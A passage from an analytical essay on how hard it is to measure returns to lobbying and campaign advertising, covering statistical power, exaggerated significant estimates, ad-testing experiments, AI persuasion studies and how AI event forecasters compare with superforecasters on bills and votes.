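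Some gaps in the records are systematic. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that companies worried about customer boycotts may avoid public contributions and use channels that are harder to trace. If those companies also have the most at stake, recorded spending is lowest where influence may be greatest. AARP, a well-known lobby for older Americans, gives nothing to candidates and relies on its members' votes instead, so a researcher who measured influence by contributions would count it as inactive.

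The benefits are just as hard to record. Nobody files a report when a regulator drops an inspection or a committee never takes up a hostile bill. Even for a public bill, researchers have to estimate what it is worth to each company. Ashwin Rode and Kyle Meng did this for the Waxman–Markey bill, a 2009–2010 proposal to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, to estimate how much passage would change each company's value, then compared those estimates with lobbying expenditures. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that they estimated an average return above 400% and found that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the reduction at 13 points.

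Any error in the estimated value of a policy carries over to the return. If lobbying adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a $500 million policy and costs $3 million, the net return is $1 per dollar spent. If the policy is really worth $250 million, the net return is zero, and if it is worth $1 billion, the net return is $3 per dollar. Studying more bills would not correct a mistake in how researchers value them.

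### Advertisers have the same problem

Online retailers have advantages that researchers on lobbying lack. They can choose at random who sees an ad, they have millions of customers, and they know what each one bought. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 randomized experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on ads.

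A representative campaign cost 14 cents per person. At a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But the average person spent $7 with the retailer during the study, and the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to distinguish a 25% return from a total loss 74% of the time. With 2 million people, it would usually succeed. Distinguishing a 15% return from a −5% return, which matters a great deal to an investor, would typically take at least hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

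In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. If the estimated return were 25%, an interval that wide would run from about −25% to 75%.

A large sample alone wouldn't make up for a lack of random assignment. If an ad costs half a cent per person and each extra sale brings $30 in profit, the ad breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the retailer aims it at people who are already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is about 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. A researcher would have to remove the difference almost perfectly to see whether the ad worked. Studies of lobbying have the same problem, because lobbyists choose their bills at least as carefully as retailers choose their audiences.

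Lewis and Rao argue that companies with so little feedback have no strong reason to converge on the right budget, and they find that similar companies in the same industry spend very different amounts on ads. Lobbying budgets vary in the same way. Before the 2020 election, the toy maker Hasbro spent $400,000 on lobbying and its rival Mattel reported none. The lack of feedback is also a reason to doubt Kang's assumption that energy coalitions stop spending at the right point. If a retailer with millions of customers can't work out its average return on ads, a coalition that lobbies on a few hundred policies can hardly know its marginal return on lobbying.

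### Why significant results are too large

Suppose researchers ran the coin-toss experiment for a single Congress, with about 1,030 bills in each group. At the 10% base rate, the standard error would be 1.3 points, so an estimate would have to reach 2.6 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.2 points, every significant positive result would be more than twice the true effect.

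Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating how much statistically significant results mislead, on average, about the size and direction of an effect. The table shows this calculation for the one-Congress experiment, again assuming a $500 million policy and $3 million of lobbying.

| True effect | True return | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
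|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 0 | 7% | 3.2 points | 11% |
| 1.2 points | 1 | 15% | 3.3 points | 1% |
| 3.7 points | 5.2 | 80% | 4.1 points | almost none |

In the first two rows, a typical significant estimate implies a profit of more than $4 per dollar, whether the company really broke even or doubled its money. The average significant estimate is close to the truth only in the last row, where the study has 80% power.

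The weakness of this method is that someone has to assume a value for the true effect. Gelman and Carlin use outside evidence to choose it. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people which found that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. Other research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, statistically significant estimates from a study that size would be 25 times too large on average, and about 40% would have the wrong sign. Political spending has no comparable body of outside evidence. According to *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025), Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and said he would not use them in practice. They are still a good reason to distrust a large return from a small study.

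If researchers published every result, the exaggerated estimates and the insignificant ones would roughly balance out. When insignificant results go unpublished, the published estimates are too large on average. Lee and Lincoln's review of earlier work suggests that this may have happened with studies of political activity and company value. It describes at least a dozen studies that found a positive relationship in the United States and four that found a negative one, but only two that found no effect, even though small effects and noisy data should produce mostly inconclusive results. The review is not a systematic count, though, and Lee and Lincoln may have left out studies with little to report.

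A broader survey found much weaker effects. In *Corporate Political Activity, Public Policy Uncertainty, and Firm Outcomes*, Hadani, Bonardi and Dahan (2017) combined 93 American studies from journal articles, books and working papers. They concluded that corporate political activity has a weak effect on policy and at best a weak direct effect on company outcomes. Including unpublished work should reduce publication bias, but studies that researchers never wrote up are still missing. Combining studies doesn't remove selection bias either, so even a weak average effect could be an overestimate.

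### How much the method matters

The choice of method can change an estimate much more than chance could. In the 2018 study by Huneeus and Kim, 10% more lobbying is associated with 0.4% more sales in a simple comparison and 3.2% more with the instrument. The second estimate is about seven times the first, and for profits the gap is thirteenfold. The 95% intervals for the two sales estimates, about 0.3% to 0.6% and 1.7% to 4.7%, don't overlap. For the invented company in the section on lobbying, the simple comparison implies about $4 of profit from an extra dollar of lobbying, while the instrument implies $30.

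The two methods may also measure different things. The instrument captures the effect on companies that change their lobbying when a local politician joins a useful committee, and lobbying may be unusually valuable to them. If so, both figures could be right, and neither would apply to a company without a local politician on such a committee.

Estimates can also change a lot when a paper is revised. In their 2018 draft, Huneeus and Kim estimated the damage from lobbying at 22% of US productivity. In the version the Central Bank of Chile released in 2021, they estimate that ending lobbying would raise productivity by 6%.

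Sometimes the model's assumptions almost entirely determine the estimated return, as Kang's do. Buzard and colleagues estimate how quickly the gains from lobbying diminish, using data on what companies spent, not on what they received. They make the same assumption about when companies stop spending, so their estimate of how quickly gains diminish implies that every company that lobbies gains about $3 per dollar, before a small fixed cost. The estimate's confidence interval is very narrow, but it would be just as narrow if companies were badly wrong about what lobbying gets them.

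Another problem is that lobbying can change the value of companies that don't lobby, so comparing them with companies that do would be misleading even if lobbying were randomly assigned. Neretina found that when Congress passes a bill that companies lobbied on, companies that stayed out lose $1.9 billion in total market value. The closest competitors of the lobbying companies tend to gain, and more distant ones lose. Using the distant competitors as a baseline would therefore overstate the lobbying companies' gains, while using the close competitors would understate them.

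### Reading a wide interval

If the one-Congress experiment produced an estimate of 0.6 points, its confidence interval would run from about −2.0 to 3.2 points, which means a return between −4.3 and 4.3. That range of returns is more than eight times as wide as the typical interval in the advertising experiments.

Lobbying on these bills probably doesn't raise their chance of passing by 5 or 10 points, which rules out some of the claims lobbyists make to clients. The data don't show that lobbying has no effect, but the top of the interval isn't a reason to spend either. Values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than values near the ends, and a reader with good outside reasons to expect small effects should favor smaller values.

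Two studies also don't conflict just because one finds a statistically significant effect and the other doesn't. Estimates of 3 points (interval 0.4 to 5.6) and 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.6) could easily come from the same true effect.

A wide interval describes uncertainty about the average return, not variation in returns from one campaign to another. The average would be just as uncertain if every campaign had exactly the same effect. To do better than ordinary spending, an AI planner would have to find out where effects are larger, which takes even more data than estimating the average. If lobbying worked 1.2 points better on tax bills than on energy bills, detecting that gap would take about 78,000 bills, even if they were split evenly between the two kinds. That is four times as many as it takes to detect an average effect of the same size.

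## How much a better prediction would be worth

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change how money is spent. The company in the tariff example expects $500,000 of lobbying to add 5 percentage points to its chance of a $20 million exemption, and it breaks even at 2.5 points. Suppose an adviser offers to forecast the effect more exactly, and the company thinks the forecast is equally likely to be 7 points or 3. Both are above 2.5, so the company would lobby either way and should pay nothing for the forecast.

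If the possible answers are 8 and 2, the forecast is worth $50,000, because half the time the answer is 2 and the company avoids an expected loss of $100,000 by keeping its $500,000. If the possible answers are 10 and 0, the forecast is worth $250,000. The adviser is equally accurate in all three cases, but the forecast is worth more when the possible effects are further apart.

### Choosing the best of ten ads

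A spender with several options can use forecasts to pick the one with the highest predicted effect. The expected gain over picking at random is:

gain = accuracy × spread × expected maximum

Accuracy is the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across the options. The expected maximum is how many standard deviations the best option typically lies above the average one. If the effects follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is about 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

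Suppose a campaign has ten ads. An ad raises support for the candidate by an average of 1.2 points among people who watch it in a survey, and the spread across ads is 0.5 points. If predictions have an accuracy of 0.3, the ad predicted to do best would be expected to raise support by 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.23 points more than an average ad, a 19% improvement. The table shows the gain for other accuracies and numbers of ads.

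| Number of ads | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 14% | 24% |
| 5 | 15% | 29% | 48% |
| 10 | 19% | 38% | 64% |
| 20 | 23% | 47% | 78% |

Doubling the accuracy doubles the gain, while going from ten ads to twenty adds only about a fifth to it.

The value in dollars also depends on the budget. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races, $5 million of advertising wins 25,000 votes. If a forecast helps the campaign choose an ad that is 19% better, it wins 4,800 more votes, which would otherwise cost $960,000. With a budget of $100,000, the same forecast adds 96 votes, worth about $19,000. A $50,000 forecasting service would therefore be worth buying only for the larger campaign.

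Even a large gain in votes may hardly change who wins. In the evenly balanced Senate race described earlier, a $2 million advertising advantage raised the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. With an ad that works 38% better, the same advantage would raise it to about 55.5%.

Plant breeders use the same formula to decide which plants to keep. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* (Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the statistician William Cochran and warns that it assumes the forecasts are equally accurate for every candidate. That will rarely be true for a planner choosing among political opportunities, because it will know far more about some than others. The paper recommends pulling each estimate toward its group's average before comparing them, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable.

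Suppose one of the ads tests at 3.2 points in a small experiment with a standard error of 1 point, and another tests at 1.9 points in a large one with a standard error of 0.25. With a spread of 0.5, a planner should count only a fifth of the first ad's advantage over the average and four-fifths of the second's. The best guesses are then 1.6 points for the first ad and 1.76 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score. A planner that didn't make this adjustment would tend to pick the options it knew least about, because noisy estimates produce the most extreme scores.

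### What campaigns found when they tested their ads

The ten-ad example uses figures close to those from real campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The experiments covered 617 ads from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Swayable randomly assigned people in online surveys to watch either one of a campaign's ads or an unrelated public service announcement, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

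The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results. Four of the study's authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but other authors did the analysis and had permission to publish whatever they found.

Some ads will score better than others by luck alone, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much variation would remain without the sampling noise.

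| Races | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Spread of true effects | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.27 points | 1.42 points | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The differences between ads' effects are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues put the spread at about half the average across all their results, including how favorably people viewed the candidates, and at about 40% for vote choice in 2020 alone. The interval in the middle row matters most for the ten-ad example. If the true spread is at the bottom of that interval, forecasts give no gain. If it is at the top, an accuracy of 0.6 gives a gain of 65%.

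Knowing that some ads work better than others helps a campaign only if it can tell which ones. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the ads on features that academics and consultants think matter, such as whether the ad was negative, aimed to make viewers angry, gave facts about policy, or had an ordinary person as the messenger. They checked whether any of these features predicted an ad's effect.

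Only one link between an ad's features and its strength held across election types, out of 39 chances to find one. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favorably in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably win more votes. Features that went with stronger ads in 2018 did not in 2020.

Within a single set of races, the main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in ads' effects on vote choice. Explaining a third corresponds to an accuracy of nearly 0.6, which would be very valuable to a campaign that had it in advance. But the researchers calculated these figures after the ads had been tested, and the patterns changed by the next election, so a consultant who learned from 2018 which ads work would have had little advantage in 2020.

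Campaigns can test their ads instead of relying on predictions. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that makes several ads at $15,000 each, tests them on survey respondents at $2.50 per respondent, and spends the rest of its budget airing the apparent winner. If the spread in the ads' effects is half the average effect, the campaign wins the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing ads, but if there is almost no spread, it should spend nothing on testing.

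| Media budget | Votes without testing | Votes with testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | about 6,600 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | about 40,200 | $124 |

A campaign with five times the money wins five times the votes without testing and six times as many with it, because it can afford to test more ads, and test them more precisely, and then shows the winner to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. Testing has already spread. Swayable tested ads for Democrats in 20 of the 36 House races rated as toss-ups in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018.

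These gains assume that the ads that do best in a survey also do best on election day, which Hewitt and colleagues say nobody has tested. An ad that impresses people at first may lose its effect faster than a duller one. In other studies, ads that did better in one test also tended to do better in another six months later, but both tests were surveys. If the correlation between an ad's effect in a survey and its effect on real votes were 0.5, even a perfect survey test would predict the effect on votes with an accuracy of only 0.5, and the gain from choosing among ten ads would be 32% instead of 64%.

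### What a forecast adds to a test

Testing also limits what an AI forecast of ad effects could be worth, because a campaign can buy similar information from survey respondents. A test's accuracy depends on its standard error:

accuracy = spread ÷ √(spread² + standard error²)

With a spread of 0.5 points, a test needs a standard error of about 1.6 points to reach an accuracy of 0.3, and about 0.67 points to reach 0.6. Voting intentions in a close race have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a campaign would need roughly 1,000 respondents per ad to reach 0.3 and 5,600 to reach 0.6. At $2.50 a respondent, testing ten ads would cost about $25,000 at the lower accuracy and $140,000 at the higher. Adjusting for respondents' party and other traits would reduce both costs.

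A forecast with an accuracy of 0.6 would win the $5 million campaign about 9,600 more votes, worth $1.9 million, than picking an ad at random. It would save the campaign only $140,000 compared with running the test. If the forecast could be made from scripts, the campaign could save another $135,000 by producing one ad instead of ten, and it could compare a hundred scripts as easily as ten. But any campaign can get most of the $1.9 million by testing its ads, without AI.

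Lobbyists can't run an equivalent test of ten approaches to a tax bill, because there is only one Congress to try them on. A good forecast would therefore have no cheap alternative, but the lack of trials would also make it hard to learn how to forecast.

### Striking out the duds

Lobbying is also where better selection could matter most, because the returns are so unequal. Suppose a trade association is considering twenty lobbying efforts at $1 million each. Two will each bring its members $15 million they would not otherwise get, and the other eighteen will bring in nothing. Funding all twenty would cost $20 million and bring in $30 million, a return of 50%.

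Now suppose a planner strikes some of the efforts off the list.

| What the association funds | Cost | Payout | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty efforts | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million | 50% |
| All but nine duds | $11 million | $30 million | $19 million | 173% |
| All but nine duds and one winner | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Only the two winners | $2 million | $30 million | $28 million | 1,400% |

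Striking out nine duds more than triples the return. But if the planner also strikes out one of the winners, the return falls back to 50% and the association makes half the profit it would have made without the planner. Striking out ten efforts at random would, on average, also remove nine duds and one winner, so the planner has done no better than chance even though it correctly identified half of the duds.

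An effort that fails loses $1 million, while skipping one that would have succeeded gives up $14 million in profit. The association should drop an effort only if its chance of paying off is below 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Without a forecast, the estimated chance for each effort is 10%. A forecast that lowers the estimate for one effort to 8% shouldn't change the decision, even if it is accurate, because an 8% chance of $15 million is worth $1.2 million, more than the $1 million the effort costs.

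If the planner strikes out half of the duds, it saves the association $9 million. It then raises expected profit as long as its chance of striking out any given winner is below 32%. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss from striking out winners is $2.8 million, and the association is $6.2 million better off on average.

The percentage return can make a planner look better than it is. Cutting nine duds raises the return from 50% to 173%, but profit rises only from $10 million to $19 million. The extra $9 million is the money the association didn't spend on the duds. It could gain more by spending that money on other efforts, but only if it could find some as good as the original twenty.

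In this example, the standard deviation of the payoffs is $4.5 million, three times the average payoff of $1.5 million. For ads in the 2020 races, the standard deviation was less than half the average. Prediction could therefore be worth proportionally much more in lobbying, if an AI system could predict those payoffs with useful accuracy. The selection formula gives only a rough estimate of how much more, because it assumes that payoffs follow a bell curve, and nearly all the payoffs in this example are zero.

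### Persuading better is a different advantage

AI can also make persuasion itself stronger or cheaper, which helps a campaign even without a forecast. If an AI system rewrote all ten ads so that each worked 38% better, a campaign that picked one at random would gain, on average, as many votes as it would by choosing among the original ads with an accuracy of 0.6. If the rewriting also widened the differences between the ads' effects in proportion, doing both would gain about 90% more votes than picking an original ad at random.

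The evidence for stronger persuasion is good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The AI systems changed people's attitudes more than either group did, and in a separate test raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Coached debaters could match an AI system that was slowed to human speed and limited to shorter messages. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering more information, and doesn't show that it can predict which argument will work. The effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

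*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of older models and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than real campaign ads in survey experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that a conversation with one of these models raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad.

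It is less clear whether AI makes persuasion cheaper, because a campaign first has to get voters to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how the campaign recruits people, compared with $100 for YouTube ads.

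That comparison favors the chatbot, because it assumes that conversations work as well in a real campaign as in a survey, while ads keep only 1% of their survey effect. The 1% was the lowest figure from the 12 experts consulted. If ads kept 14%, the median expert's figure, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that even if half of all American adults saw the invitation to chat, the campaign would gain only about 57,000 votes nationwide.

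## Forecasting political events, and where forecasting stops

A company can't run a test to find out whether a tax bill will pass, as a campaign can to find out whether its ads work, so it has to rely on an event forecast, which is an estimated probability that something will happen. AI systems have recently become about as good at event forecasts as the best people. These systems can help a spender find the contests that are still open, but no forecaster can remove all the uncertainty in politics, and nobody knows how much will always remain.

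### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose 20 bills come before a legislature and 10 of them pass.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
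|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for every bill | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 90% for ten bills, of which nine pass; 10% for the other ten, of which one passes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% for the same two groups of ten | 0.10 |

The cautious and sharp forecasters are both calibrated, meaning that events they give a particular probability happen about that often. But the cautious one doesn't help anyone choose between bills. The overconfident forecaster sorts the bills exactly as the sharp one does but scores slightly worse, because a bill that fails after a forecast of 100% adds a squared error of 1, compared with 0.81 after a forecast of 90%.

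### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems have probably caught up with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half, called market questions, come from betting and forecasting platforms.

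The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be about a 41% chance of a gap as large as the one the institute measured. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a different contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. In four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points a question. Metaculus reports that in the spring of 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 0.26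 points in the summer, a gap well within the range of chance.

Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is roughly like giving 61% to what actually happened when the other side gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%.

The best individuals are still better than the best single bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no questions, the form most political questions take. But the spring tournament had only 63 yes-or-no questions, so this could easily be luck.

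How impressive a bot looks also depends on which people it is compared with. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 people in the platform's open Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

### Disputes over the tests

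Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published the most detailed objections to the ForecastBench results. It has a commercial interest in disputing them, but several of its points are sound.

The superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that improve every month are being compared with two-year-old answers from people who normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals answer new questions every season, and its results also show AI and human forecasters performing almost equally well.

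Another objection is that the questions are too easy, or easy in ways that favor machines. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that data series come with long histories and clear base rates, which AI systems can process quickly. This objection was strong in April 2026, when the superforecasters still led on market questions, but it weakened at the end of June, when Cassi's system passed them there too. Still, some market questions are also about statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and others are nearly settled. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that half of the market questions were priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%.

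AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and the institute found that the answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price each forecaster had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both would have passed a significance test without that correction, which is some evidence that they beat the price, because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

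The superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying can't explain why an AI system would match them. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. How well AI forecasts without a price to copy matters more to a spender, because there is no betting market on a clause in a subcommittee draft, as there usually is on a Senate race. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The gap is probably smaller for the leading systems, which use research tools that these models lacked.

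Profits from betting would be good evidence of independent skill, because nobody makes money by copying the market price. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder whose AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. On fair bets, luck alone could do that for at most one bettor in about 57,000. That makes skill likely, but Kalshi has many customers, and someone that lucky might well go on to found a forecasting company.

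The hardest objection to answer is that few of the questions are long-range. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment notes that those resolved so far are mostly short-term. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved by the end of May. A Congress lasts two years, and the companies that gained from the China tariff exemptions had made their contributions two years before the tariffs began. Matching professionals on questions that resolve by May is weak evidence of how well a system can forecast two years ahead.

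Testing systems on past events would be quicker than waiting for new ones, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. *Large Language Models* (2024) includes a test in which a model reads the summary of a congressional bill and predicts whether it will pass. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any information from after the bill's introduction. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews research finding that such instructions don't reliably work. A model trained on the result can't easily reproduce the prediction it would have made without it, so a high score on old bills may show only that the model has memorized the results.

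AI forecasting has had little testing on politics specifically. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from three AI companies next to those of political experts, which should allow a direct comparison once the outcomes of enough events are known. The experts' forecasts aren't well calibrated either, so the project also publishes a version that corrects for their pessimism.

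### Bills and votes

The best forecasting study of congressional bills predates modern language models. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, predicted whether 68,863 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015 would become law. For each Congress, Nay trained the system only on data from earlier ones. The system used each bill's text and facts such as the number of cosponsors and the sponsor's party and committee seats.

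About 4% of the bills became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would be right 96% of the time without identifying any that would pass. Nay therefore relied on Brier scores.

| Information used | Brier score | Chance of ranking a bill that became law above one that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Past share of bills enacted, by chamber | 0.035 | 58% |
| Text and context when the bill was introduced | 0.029 | 85% |
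| Latest text and context | 0.021 | 96% |

The system reduced the Brier score by 17% when it forecast at a bill's introduction and by 40% when it used the latest information. Part of the 40% reduction comes from clues that appear when a bill is already succeeding. For example, the Affordable Care Act started as a short bill about housing taxes for service members and was 906 pages long shortly before it became law. Anyone who saw it at that length could tell that congressional leaders supported it.

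Current models read bills far better than Nay's system did, but it's hard to measure how much this helps because they may remember what happened to past bills. A convincing test would have a model forecast the outcome of every bill at the start of a Congress, then check the forecasts two years later.

Researchers have used language models more often to predict how individual legislators will vote. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) had a model play each of 432 members of the US House. The model received a profile of the member that included 20 past votes, and considered the bill as an independent expert, a servant of the district and a party follower. Simulated party leaders and committee chairs voted first, and the other members saw those votes before casting their own. The best version predicted 91% to 92% of votes correctly, while five systems trained on voting records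 got 81% to 92%.

The study does not compare these results with a simple party-line rule, which would predict that every member votes with the party's majority. We therefore can't tell how much of the 92% accuracy reflects an understanding of the bill or the member. Accuracy fell to about 81% when Li and colleagues removed the step in which leaders vote first, which suggests that much of the system's accuracy comes from following the leaders. Swapping the names of members with opposing views lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the model wasn't relying only on memorized votes.

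Two studies of the European Parliament do include a simple baseline. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) gave models a member's speech in a debate and asked how the member voted. The test had equal numbers of votes for and against.

| Method | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% |
| Assuming members vote the way their political group usually does | 65% |
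| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 67% |
| Mistral Large, a bigger open model | 75% |
| Knowing how most of the member's group voted on that proposal | 88% |

The small model barely beat a forecast based on the group's usual position, even though it was given what the member said about the proposal. Commercial models did better overall than open ones. The last row shows that knowing what each group had decided on a given proposal helped more than the speeches helped either open model. Forecasting the vote therefore mostly means forecasting what a few group leaders will decide.

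*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) covers 47 important votes from 2024. Its main model, which finished training before the first of these votes, scored 0.793 in predicting members' votes, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Assuming that everybody votes in favor scored 0.666. The strongest predictor was the member's national party. The model predicted a political group's majority position correctly 86% of the time. It did worst for groups on the far left and right, and it almost never predicted an abstention.

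A model that predicts 92% of individual votes correctly in a chamber of 435 still gets about 35 wrong, more than enough to miscall a close result if the errors favor the same side. Close votes are also the only ones a lobbyist could hope to change by persuading a handful of members. Most bills expire without a vote, and even a system that predicted roll calls perfectly would help little in predicting whether the leadership will schedule one.

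### Finding the contests that are still open

Event forecasts can save a spender from paying for something that is nearly certain to happen. If a bill has a 95% chance of passing, its supporters can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. An opponent could lower it by up to 95 points, but a forecast that high usually means the bill already has the votes. Money spent on safe election races buys little for the same reason.

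But money can't always change the outcome of a contest that looks even. A forecaster may give a bill a 50% chance because a few votes are undecided, or because the committee chair has privately decided and the forecaster doesn't know which way. Lobbying is likely to be wasted in the second case, even though the probability is the same.

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 bills a 50% chance of passing, but officials have already privately decided 80 of them. Lobbying costs a company $500,000 per bill. On each of the 20 open bills, it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $20 million gain, worth $1 million on average. On the other 80, it has no effect. Lobbying on all 100 would cost $50 million and bring in $20 million, a return of −60%. A better forecaster who knew all the private decisions would rate those 80 bills near 0% or 100%. The company could then lobby only on the open bills,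 spending $10 million to bring in $20 million.

A partial improvement may not be enough. If the forecaster identified only 40 of the 80 settled bills, the company would spend $30 million and gain $20 million. It would break even only if the forecaster identified 60. The calculation also assumes that lobbying works on the open bills, which an event forecast can't test.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a related point. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and a year earlier had thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. The harder problem, in de Neufville's view, is knowing what to do with a forecast. A single probability doesn't tell a decision maker why an outcome is likely or what would make it more or less so.

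AI's biggest advantage here may be its low cost. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. One forecast that Scott Alexander bought took five minutes and cost $8. Congress considers about 9,800 bills in a two-year term, according to Nay's data, so forecasting each bill once at that price would cost about $79,000. Updating every forecast weekly for two years would cost about $8 million, while companies and interest groups spend more than $10 billion on federal lobbying in that time. No human team could follow every bill that closely. Most bills would not interest any given company, but a company might learn of an obscure provision before its rivals did.

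AI can also help predict where those rivals will turn up. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained models on the text of about 100,000 bills to predict which ones had attracted lobbyists. The best accuracy was 78%, compared with 53% for always guessing yes. It rose to about 88% when the models only had to distinguish the most heavily lobbied bills from those with no lobbying. But these models predict where lobbying happens, which is a poor guide to where it succeeds.

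### What no forecaster can know

Forecasts can be wrong because the forecaster lacks information that exists or fails to use it, which is ignorance. The uncertainty left after a forecaster has used all the information that exists at the time is irreducible. For example, an outsider's uncertainty about a senator's vote is ignorance if the senator has decided but hasn't announced it, and irreducible if the senator hasn't decided and will be swayed by a conversation next month that nobody has planned yet.

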